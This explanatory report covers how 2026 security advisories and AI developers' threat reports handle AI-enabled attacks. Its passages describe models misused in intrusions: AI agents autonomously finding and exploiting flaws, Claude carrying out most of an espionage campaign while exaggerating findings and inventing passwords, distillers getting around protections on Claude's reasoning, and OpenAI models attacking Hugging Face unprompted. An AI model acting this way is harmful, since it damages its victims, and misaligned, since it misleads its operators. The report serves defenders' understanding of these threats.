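The check for intruders is new. It is needed because a patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. CISA's guidance sets out a timetable, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises. Within two hours of the catalogue entry, staff should decide whether they need to make the check. Within 24 hours they should save any evidence that would be lost if the machine were switched off, and then install the patch. Patching and restarting first may erase traces of the attack. They should analyse the evidence on the second day and report on the third.

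FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, says agencies must follow the full timetable from 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting such deadlines in the autumn. It gave agencies until 2 November to fix one of the two Ivanti flaws and check for intruders, and until 13 November to fix the other. FedRAMP will also require cloud providers to follow matching rules from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027, so the directive will also affect some private companies.

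CISA found that only 1% of vulnerabilities at one large agency fell into the three-day group and that 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right, because the 1% is a share of all vulnerabilities. The ones attackers exploit usually give them total control, so a large share of new catalogue entries may qualify for the three-day deadline.

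The record under the old rules gives some support to Beardsley's doubts. According to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. These figures are not limited to federal agencies, so they are weak evidence of how well a binding order works. But the order was also fairly lenient. SecurityWeek notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. Dropping the low-risk work should help, though a hospital, for example, will still need just as long to test a patch on a system that nurses use all night.

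The directive also fits poorly with services that the vendor runs itself. On 23 November CISA listed a flaw in Mail Assure, N-able's email filter, and gave agencies three days to address it. *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that N-able had already repaired the flaw over the weekend and had found only one affected server, its own. Customers of the hosted service had little left to patch, although they still had reason to ask what the intruders might have seen. Most people also use frontier AI models through a service that the developer runs, so a catalogue of patches is of limited help with flaws in the models.

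### 33 days with Cisco Expressway

The Expressway case shows that much of an operator's exposure can come before an official deadline is set. Cisco published its bulletin and the fix on 21 October. F6's findings came out by 19 November, and CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on Friday 20 November. Infosecurity Magazine reported that federal agencies had until Monday 23 November to install the fix.

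| Stage | Dates | Length | What an operator could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix available, before F6's report | 21 October to 19 November | 29 days | The flaw is critical; Cisco knows of no attacks |
| Attack public, flaw not yet in the catalogue | 19 to 20 November | 1 day | Intruders have used it against at least one company |
| Catalogue entry to federal deadline | 20 to 23 November | 3 days | CISA has confirmed attacks |
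| Total | 21 October to 23 November | 33 days | |

An agency that waited for the catalogue entry and patched on the last day allowed would have met its deadline but left the flaw open for 33 days after the fix came out. CISA's order covered only the last three of those days, most of them a weekend. The table leaves out the period before 21 October, when the flaw existed but customers had no fix.

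It is unclear how many of the 33 days were dangerous. F6 said only that the attack came soon after somebody published a working exploit, and CISA has released no details of the attacks it knows about. But operators could not have known in advance when attacks would begin, so the safe choice was to assume the danger began when the patch came out, since attackers can study a patch from that day.

Under the full timetable, an agency with an exposed cluster would have had a three-day deadline, even without a catalogue entry, if CISA had judged that attackers could automate the attack. Counted from the release of the fix, that deadline would have been 24 October, nearly four weeks before F6's report.

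On 23 November, Cisco's bulletin still said, as it had on 21 October, that the company knew of no malicious use. Inside IT's *Kritische Lücke in Cisco Expressway wird angegriffen* also noted that the bulletin had not been updated. An administrator who consulted the manufacturer, as security training usually recommends, would have found the right patch but been misled about how urgent it was.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

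The Expressway attack was slow by the standards of 2026. The Recorded Future adviser's estimate of 24 hours from vulnerability to exploit suggests that many attackers have working code within a day. But they may not use it on a given victim that quickly, and individual cases vary widely.

In the BeyondTrust case, attackers began using the flaw within four days of its publication. Attacks on a flaw in Cisco's Unified Communications Manager, which runs office telephone systems, took longer to appear. Cisco released the patch on 3 June 2026, and the security firm Defused saw the first attacks on the weekend of 20 and 21 June, 17 or 18 days later. Help Net Security's *Cisco Unified CM flaw actively exploited to drop webshells (CVE-2026-20230)* (2026) reports that researchers published their exploit the following Tuesday. The attackers had evidently worked out or obtained a method of their own,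 so an operator who waited for a public exploit before patching would have patched after the attacks began.

These delays of about four, 18 and at most 29 days are all shorter than the median of 43 days that organisations took to fix catalogued flaws. They come from cases that made the news, and attackers never exploit the great majority of vulnerabilities. But an organisation that patches at the usual speed will often patch too late for the few that attackers do exploit.

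Attackers exploit zero-days before the flaws are disclosed. When CISA listed the Expressway flaw, it also listed one in VMware's vCenter that suspected Chinese spies had been using for months. A faster patch deadline would not have stopped attacks during those months, which is a good argument for the directive's check for intruders.

AI shortens the delay mainly by doing work that used to need a specialist. An attacker can give a model the old and new versions of a program, ask what the patch changed, and have it write and test code that attacks the old version. The defender can use the same model to understand the patch, but still has to test it, find all the affected machines and arrange a time to restart them. The growth in n-day attacks that Google's analysts saw in 2026 fits this explanation. Attackers don't usually reveal how they wrote an exploit, so it is difficult to say how much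 of the change is due to AI.

Attackers who use AI don't always hurry. Cisco disclosed a flaw in BroadWorks, a telephone platform, on 19 August, and CISA listed it as exploited only in November. AndreyEx's *CISA сообщает, что критическая уязвимость Cisco RCE активно используется в атаках* reports a finding by the firm Malbear Labs that Chinese-speaking attackers had used the flaw in autonomous AI attacks on a European telecom provider and 13 organisations that used its data centres. An agent that can try every known flaw with little effort has no reason to skip old ones, so AI makes late patching more dangerous and also leaves less time for early patching.

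### The distillation advisory: suspects but no patch

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the six companies have collected billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024.

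According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. They spread requests across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of "transfer stations", which are relays that hide where a request comes from. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies also try to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

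Most of this involves no software flaw. A model that answers a copier's question is doing what it does for every other user, so the developer can't fix that behavior without making the model useless. An ordinary operator, such as a hospital or a bank, can do almost nothing with the warning. The organizations that can act are a few model developers, the cloud companies that resell access, and the *aggregators* that offer many models through one account.

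ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists three immediate steps the agencies asked for: better detection, altered responses to suspected copiers, and more information sharing between companies.

For detection, developers can look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A safety team could start using this advice the same day. But a legitimate business that runs AI agents overnight would show the same signs, especially if it had just opened several accounts. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks, which would help distinguish such businesses from transfer stations, though a transfer station could recruit real people to pass the checks.

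The advice on altered responses is more contentious. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says providers may give suspected copiers shallower reasoning or inconsistent style, or send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. A real copier who was told would switch accounts, but a wrongly suspected customer who wasn't told would pay for one model, receive another, and be unable to appeal. Providers could limit this harm by asking for proof of identity first and making secret changes only when the evidence is strong.

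Sharing is the step most likely to expose a campaign spread over many companies. A developer may see only a reseller's traffic, while the reseller knows who pays. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. An advisory can encourage this but cannot give companies legal protection for it. Antitrust worries had already limited sharing among the Frontier Model Forum's members, and the 2015 Act may not cover distillation.

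The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, so the accused companies can read the list of warning signs too. Those companies could avoid detection by adding pauses to their traffic or raising each account's use more slowly. The agencies say the companies already test the quality of the answers they receive to spot countermeasures. The warning signs will therefore probably lose value faster than a software fix would.

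The document covers two parts of an advisory well, the danger and what to do about it, but is weak on timing. It calls for immediate action but sets no date, and it describes conduct that had been going on for almost two years. Some of the content doesn't help defenders block or patch anything. For instance, the agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation, which matters to investors and to officials who set export controls. The document is closer to a long-term threat report with a page of urgent advice attached.

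The agencies state as fact that the six companies extracted the data, and use "likely" only for the Chinese government's awareness of it. Earlier accusations are consistent with the extraction claim. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI investigated DeepSeek in 2025 and that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in 2026. Both developers are well placed to know because they can see their own account records, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

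The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful in research, but say that industrial-scale campaigns form the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. At least one American company has distilled another's models. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. An accused company could fairly cite this against anyone who treats distillation as theft in itself, but that would not answer the more specific charges that the six companies hid their location, pooled accounts and broke the terms of their access.

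The agencies could have made the warning more useful by splitting it into two versions. One, shared with developers and cloud companies under an AMBER label, would have contained the account patterns and relay addresses, which would stay useful longer if they weren't published. The other would have given the public the accusation and enough of the evidence to judge it.

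## Long-term threat reports

Two days after the US agencies issued their warning about distillation, Anthropic published figures for the same practice. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over two weeks in July to DeepSeek. Of the seven Chinese companies Anthropic accused, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime were on the agencies' list of six. Officials and other developers can use these totals to judge how large the practice is, though a cloud company can't use them to block anything.

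Long-term threat reports take three main forms. In a *developer's misuse report*, a company describes what the owners of banned accounts were trying to do with its models. In a *trend analysis*, a security team looks for patterns in the attacks it has investigated, whichever AI model the attackers used. A *government forecast* estimates how a threat will develop over the next few years, usually based partly on secret intelligence. Google combines the first two forms because it makes the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies.

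### From a tip to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps the company's investigators follow. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify the people behind it if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards, and share what they learned when it is relevant to others.

One case in the September report began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The user told the model to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. Investigators linked the user to an influence group that they believe Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. Anthropic removed the account and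 built automated detection for similar behaviour.

Anthropic's staff could see details that listeners could not, including employment contracts that demanded political loyalty and a scoring system for deciding which journalists to fire. They could also see that Claude had refused to name real people as militants, and that the user had then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. But the company cannot see what happens to material after it leaves its platform, so it had to rely on public sources and other companies' data to judge the audience.

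### Four publishers compared

Google's reports are the most regular. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* came out in November 2025, with further editions in February, May, September and November 2026. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, but its next general report did not appear until 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In between, Anthropic published narrower studies, including one on distillation and the one on 832 banned accounts.

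OpenAI has moved from collections of cases to shorter reports. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ranges from romance scams to a Chinese influence operation. In June the company described two groups of accounts that were probably Chinese, and in August it described a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

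Microsoft publishes a broad Digital Defense Report every autumn and separate reports on single campaigns, such as its July account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

| Publisher | Frequency | Choice of cases | Indicators | Attribution and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | The most notable and novel misuse of Claude | Yes, for most of the hacking cases in September | Names some companies and groups; "high confidence" for distillation, "likely" or "consistent with" elsewhere |
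| OpenAI | At least four in 2026 | One or two influence operations per report since June | Mainly the names of fake organisations and websites | Gives the country of origin, but often not the organisation responsible |
| Google | Roughly quarterly | Notable cases from break-ins, Gemini accounts and its own research | Some, in collections for registered users of its security platform | Names known groups where it can; attaches confidence levels to particular judgements |
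| Microsoft | Yearly overview, plus single cases | Totals across its customers; campaigns that it tracks | Usually in the single-case reports | Uses its own names for groups, with provisional labels for those it has not fully identified |

Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse". It also publishes indicators selectively. For a network of fake dating apps, it published only the addresses and domains that it believed the operators controlled, and sent details about the app stores directly to Apple and Google. One published address dated from April, five months before the report, so it was more useful for searching old logs than for stopping a new attack.

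The same confidence level can also rest on very different evidence. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day in a tool for administering computers. The exploit contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of AI-written code. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot for the code. Google's analysts add that the flaw was a mistake in the tool's logic, a kind that models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss.

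Users reveal so much about themselves that developers can sometimes identify individuals. Anthropic found that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group, GTG-10007, were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. But knowing who typed the prompts does not establish who ordered the work. In OpenAI's Iranian case, the activity looked like the work of a hired contractor, but OpenAI could not identify the contractor.

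### What the 2026 reports found

The developers disagreed most visibly about whether attackers still needed people to run their attacks. On 8 September Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two days later Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, whose agents searched live web applications for weaknesses and tried to exploit them without supervision. Both accounts could be accurate, because Google was describing only what its own analysts had seen, and the people behind GTG-50020 still chose the targets.

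By 16 November Google had found an example of its own. A system called exploit_agent, discovered on an exposed server, turned newly released patches into attacks without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish. Google's wording, which Otto also quotes, is narrower and covers the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for later stages of an intrusion, but the quoted finding doesn't establish that agents carried out those stages alone. Google named no group or state. It described the operators as Russian-speaking mainly because the code contained Russian comments, which are fairly weak evidence because attackers often reuse other people's code.

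Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) gives other figures from the November report. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Attackers who had stolen access to companies' AI accounts sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. After PHP's emergency patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

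Anthropic gives figures on how much a few people can now do. A single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

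Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. This affects how investigators work, because for years they had treated an elaborate operation as a sign of a well-funded state. The company adds that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious ones. More autonomy lets attackers work faster and at lower cost but does not necessarily make each attack more harmful.

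Google and Anthropic both found a trade in stolen access to AI models, which is stronger evidence than either report alone. Thieves can resell the access or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to come from the victim's account. The hacktivist's campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for a month. Operators can act on this trend by protecting their AI keys as carefully as their important passwords, which they can do without any indicators.

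The findings on influence operations are more reassuring. Anthropic described nine operations, and most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. One French advertising agency had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but there was no sign that the sites had found a real audience. In August OpenAI reported similarly low reach for the fake Israeli think tank. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* notes that OpenAI has repeatedly reported that operators add AI to existing routines mainly to work more efficiently.

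OpenAI's October case was an exception. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five on a six-level scale, the highest rating it has given so far. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

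The two developers also agree on how propaganda reaches people. OpenAI found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. AI has made propaganda much easier to write, but propagandists still need somebody with an audience to distribute it. Both developers rate impact on the same scale, which makes their cases easier to compare.

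Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, which covers the year to June 2025, found that extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, while espionage alone accounted for 4%. Readers of the developers' case studies could easily conclude that espionage is more common, because state spying makes a more notable case than another ransomware attack.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

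The best-known misuse report is Anthropic's November 2025 report on the campaign against about 30 organisations. It gives only approximate dates for the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects suspicious activity on Claude |
| The following ten days | Staff investigate, ban accounts as they find them, notify affected organisations "as appropriate" and work with authorities |
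| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 14 November | Anthropic corrects a claim about the speed of the attack |

Anthropic did not say when it notified each victim, so outsiders cannot tell whether a victim heard on the first day or the tenth. The public found out roughly two months after detection.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. Their targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its results.

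Several security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, objected to the absence of indicators and thought existing defences would probably detect the common open-source tools the attackers used. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else.

The complaint about missing indicators concerns both blocking attacks and checking Anthropic's account. The omission probably made little difference to blocking, because the attackers had had two months to change their servers and affected organisations could have received the details privately. But it made the account much harder to check. With the attackers' addresses, a network company with old traffic records could have compared them with those of known Chinese groups. Without them, outsiders had to take the attribution on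 trust. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign provides little independent confirmation, since MITRE generally compiles such entries from published reports.

Anthropic's correction the next day dealt only with how fast Claude had made requests, and the company seems not to have published a detailed reply about indicators. It has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report lists internet addresses, domains or other traces for most of the hacking cases.

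Later evidence addresses Tentler's doubt better than the original report did. Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted the same way of working, and Google has found comparable systems in its own investigations. The 80–90% figure is still hard to interpret because counting actions can give human decisions almost no weight. An agent may run thousands of routine checks while a person makes five decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

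### Government forecasts and their record

Developers describe what has already happened on their platforms, but an organisation planning its security budget also needs forecasts. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. British intelligence analysts use set terms for rough probabilities, so "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "unlikely" 25–35%. The table compares some of the centre's main predictions with the situation in December 2026.

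| Prediction in May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help attackers exploit known flaws and shorten the time between disclosure and attack | Almost certain | Correct so far; one estimate of the time to an exploit fell from 72 hours to 24 in a year |
| More states and non-state groups will gain AI-enabled hacking tools | Highly likely | Correct; users of such tools range from state spies to a lone hacktivist |
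| A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many that don't | Almost certain | Plausible, but the centre set no measure for testing it |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will occur before 2027 | Unlikely | Very close to happening, or already has, depending on the definition |

The last prediction is the most informative because events could clearly prove it wrong. Google's exploit_agent automatically found and attacked flaws, but mostly in ordinary websites, and the centre might not call such attacks advanced. The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger counterexample, since nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack the company. However, the centre was writing about human attackers and expected skilled people to stay involved in their operations. No criminal or spy is publicly known to have used AI to carry out an equally advanced attack without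 any human direction.

Even a clear counterexample would not prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 30% probability happen fairly often. But a hospital manager who took "unlikely before 2027" as a reason to wait would have been unprepared.

The centre also expected that only highly capable states would be able to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Anthropic's cases suggest that this advantage has eroded faster than expected, although "full potential" is vague enough that the prediction could still be defended. The centre was right about the direction of change but underestimated its speed. Most of its near-certain predictions were fairly obvious, and its less obvious ones have been less accurate.

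In June 2026, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement on AI and cyber threats. Such a statement carries more authority than one agency's assessment, but all five governments have to accept the wording, which tends to favour general warnings over dated predictions that could later prove wrong.

### What a developer's report can establish

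A good case study can prove that a type of misuse has happened at least once. It is much weaker evidence of how common that misuse is, because developers can report only the cases they catch.

The study of 832 accounts is an example. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya for its clients, highlights the finding that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. But Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its own investigations, and both may detect malware more easily than innocent-looking research on a target.

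Suppose that 1,000 malicious users include 300 who write malware and 700 who only research their targets. If the developer catches 60% of the first group and 12% of the second, it bans 180 malware writers and 84 researchers. Malware writers then make up 68% of the banned accounts, although they are only 30% of the malicious users. In general, if *p* is the true share of malware writers, and *a* and *b* are the chances of catching each type, their share among the banned accounts is

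*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The share equals *p* only if the developer catches both types at the same rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the developer can calculate the real ones, because nobody knows how many malicious users it missed. Trends have the same problem, since a better malware filter would raise the share even if users behaved as before.

Each developer also sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different stages of their work. In Anthropic's dating-app case, Claude handled the conversations while other companies' models did narrower tasks such as processing images. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer does not appear in any developer's account records, though Google may still find traces when it investigates the attack on the victim. Long-term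 reports therefore probably overstate the importance of commercial models and of attackers who are careless about being watched.

The evidence inside the accounts can be misleading too. Much of what OpenAI knew about the October campaign came from progress reports that the Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT for their superiors. According to CNA, the operators also asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI searched for outside confirmation but could not corroborate every claim. It had better evidence in Peru, where a local news outlet had reported on one of the school events.

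The companies can also benefit from what they report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI depends on such data centres, and its report could make genuine local opponents look like dupes of a foreign government, although the company called the underlying debate legitimate. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because their safeguards were weaker. This may well be true, but it also helps Anthropic promote Fable.

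Google sells security services, so it has an interest in readers' alarm. It has also announced turning points quite often. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of a "new operational phase of AI abuse". In May 2026 it described use on an "industrial scale", and in November it said in a headline that the activity had crossed "a significant threshold". AI has improved quickly enough that all three descriptions may be fair, but the findings are a better basis for comparison than the headlines.

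The strongest reason to take developers' reports seriously is that only developers hold the account records. Even a government may not know about a campaign until a developer mentions it. Without these reports, outsiders would know much less about how attackers plan and divide their work. The companies also publish some embarrassing facts. For example, Anthropic admitted that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got around its protection for Claude's reasoning, and that its model had carried out parts of real intrusions.

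Outside evidence can confirm individual cases, as Microsoft's tracking of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks did for part of Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, but it can't correct for how a developer chooses which cases to publish. The developer could reduce that problem by stating how many operations it investigated and how it selected the published ones. It could also let independent researchers examine a random sample of banned accounts, with personal details removed, to estimate how typical the published cases are of the misuse the developer catches. The sample would still exclude accounts the developer never noticed.

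## When to warn at once and when to wait for a fuller analysis

An investigator with an unfinished finding can warn people now or keep working until the evidence is better. The choice depends partly on which kind of document the reader needs.

| | Short-term advisory | Long-term threat report |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What should we do now? | What is changing, and what should we plan for? |
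| Reader | Defenders and operators with exposed systems | Executives, developers' safety teams, policymakers |
| Evidence needed | Enough to justify the precaution; the attacker may be unknown | Enough to support claims about causes, culprits and trends |
| Shelf life | Hours to weeks | Months to years |
| Cost of error | If late, avoidable break-ins; if wrong, wasted work and less trust in the next warning | If late, usually little; if wrong, misdirected budgets or a false accusation |
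| What should follow | A patch, a block or a search for intruders, then updates | A changed safeguard, budget or rule, then a check on whether the forecast held |

How much evidence an advisory needs also depends on how disruptive the recommended action is. A fairly weak suspicion justifies replacing an access token, which takes a minute, but taking a website offline can cost a day's business and so needs stronger evidence.

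### A simple inequality

The choice can be written as an inequality. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a team has found what looks like a serious flaw, and a full analysis would take another two weeks. The team should warn now if

*p*(*h*·*d* − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *h* is the harm that a warning prevents per day, and *d* is the number of days gained by not waiting. *a* is the harm from tipping off attackers, and *F* is the harm from a false alarm. The left side is the expected benefit if the flaw is real, and the right side is the expected harm if it isn't.

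With *p* = 0.7, *h* = 10, *d* = 14, *a* = 60 and *F* = 40, the left side is 0.7 × (140 − 60) = 56 and the right side is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the team should warn. With the other numbers unchanged, a warning is worthwhile whenever *p* is above one third.

A short delay may still be worthwhile. If a test lasting *k* days would settle whether the flaw is real, waiting for it adds *p*·*h*·*k* of expected harm from the flaw and avoids (1 − *p*)*F* of expected harm from a false alarm. In this example, those amounts are 7*k* and 12, so the team should wait for a one-day test but not for a two-day one.

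Now suppose there is no patch, and a public warning would help attackers much more, so that *a* = 150. The left side becomes 0.7 × (140 − 150) = −7. More certainty doesn't help, because even at *p* = 1 the result is −10. The team should tell only those who can build a fix. Once the fix is ready, operators can protect themselves, and the team should redo the calculation.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and *h* depends on how many recipients act. Operators face a similar choice when a patch arrives. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance weighs a 1% risk that a patch will break something against an attack that could cost $50 million.

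### The PHP embargo

An attacker could use the two PHP flaws of October 2026, nicknamed PHP2Shell, to run commands on a server without logging in. The attack worked by making a web request fail at the wrong moment, so that PHP acted on half-finished data in its memory. PHP's maintainers had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), they knew of no way to attack it at the time and could not agree on a fix, partly because some proposals risked breaking existing programs.

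On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, reported its own findings on 24 August. The participants agreed on an *embargo*, a commitment to keep the finding private until a set date, initially 22 October. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises a report in TIME, says about 15 people worked on the problem for several weeks and the rival companies cooperated on trust, without contracts. Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, which carry much of the web's traffic, also learned of the flaws early.

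This was probably the right choice. A public warning in August would have told attackers where to look, and about 70% of websites use PHP. Operators could have done little with the warning, because no workaround removed the flaws completely. In the inequality, *a* was very large and *h* was small.

The main argument against a long embargo is that others may find the same flaw. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* cites the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that three teams found it independently within about five weeks. An attacker with a similar AI model might have found it too, and someone tried the attack before the embargo ended. The table combines times from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's review, with Amazon's observations, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

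| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong severity score and release time |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's security team announces a fix for 14:00 the next day, a day earlier than planned |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake; copies circulate after it deletes the original |
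| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts begin to reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software security firm Chainguard publishes ready-made software packages that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

None of the known leaks explains the attempt on 17 October, and Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked on a real website.

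The leak of the CVE numbers seems to have been an honest mistake. A self-employed consultant posted them on the Hacker News forum to help others prepare. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant said a contact had passed on an assurance that there was no embargo. Conditions can easily get lost when people forward a message, and the usual tools do little to prevent this. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had noted in August that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so maintainers and reporters must agree on the timing themselves.

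### A warning without the details

After the leak, PHP's team took a middle course, announcing when it would release the fix and how severe the flaws were but withholding technical details. It reserved the right to release the fix sooner if details became public or attackers began using the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that the EU's response team, CERT-EU, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare. CERT-EU advised those that could not patch at once to consider disconnecting their web applications from public networks.

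Attackers knew by then that the flaws existed, so confirming them did little further harm. Operators could use the remaining hours to arrange staff and list their servers. Webglobe, a hosting company with 1,200 servers, updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours. Its staff worked on older versions through the following day.

Many organisations went further and limited access to their sites. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among them. Australia's signals agency took down cyber.gov.au, which carried its guidance on the flaws. An agency that may have to close its website in an emergency needs a second place to publish warnings.

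Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the fix, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. These numbers overstate the danger. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and the senders labeled about a third of them as defensive. Webglobe's technology chief said the company could have claimed it repelled thousands of attacks, but that most were only scans.

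The first confirmed successful attack was on 24 October, against decoy servers run by a security researcher. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who attributes the early failures partly to a standard protection that randomizes where a program's code sits in memory.

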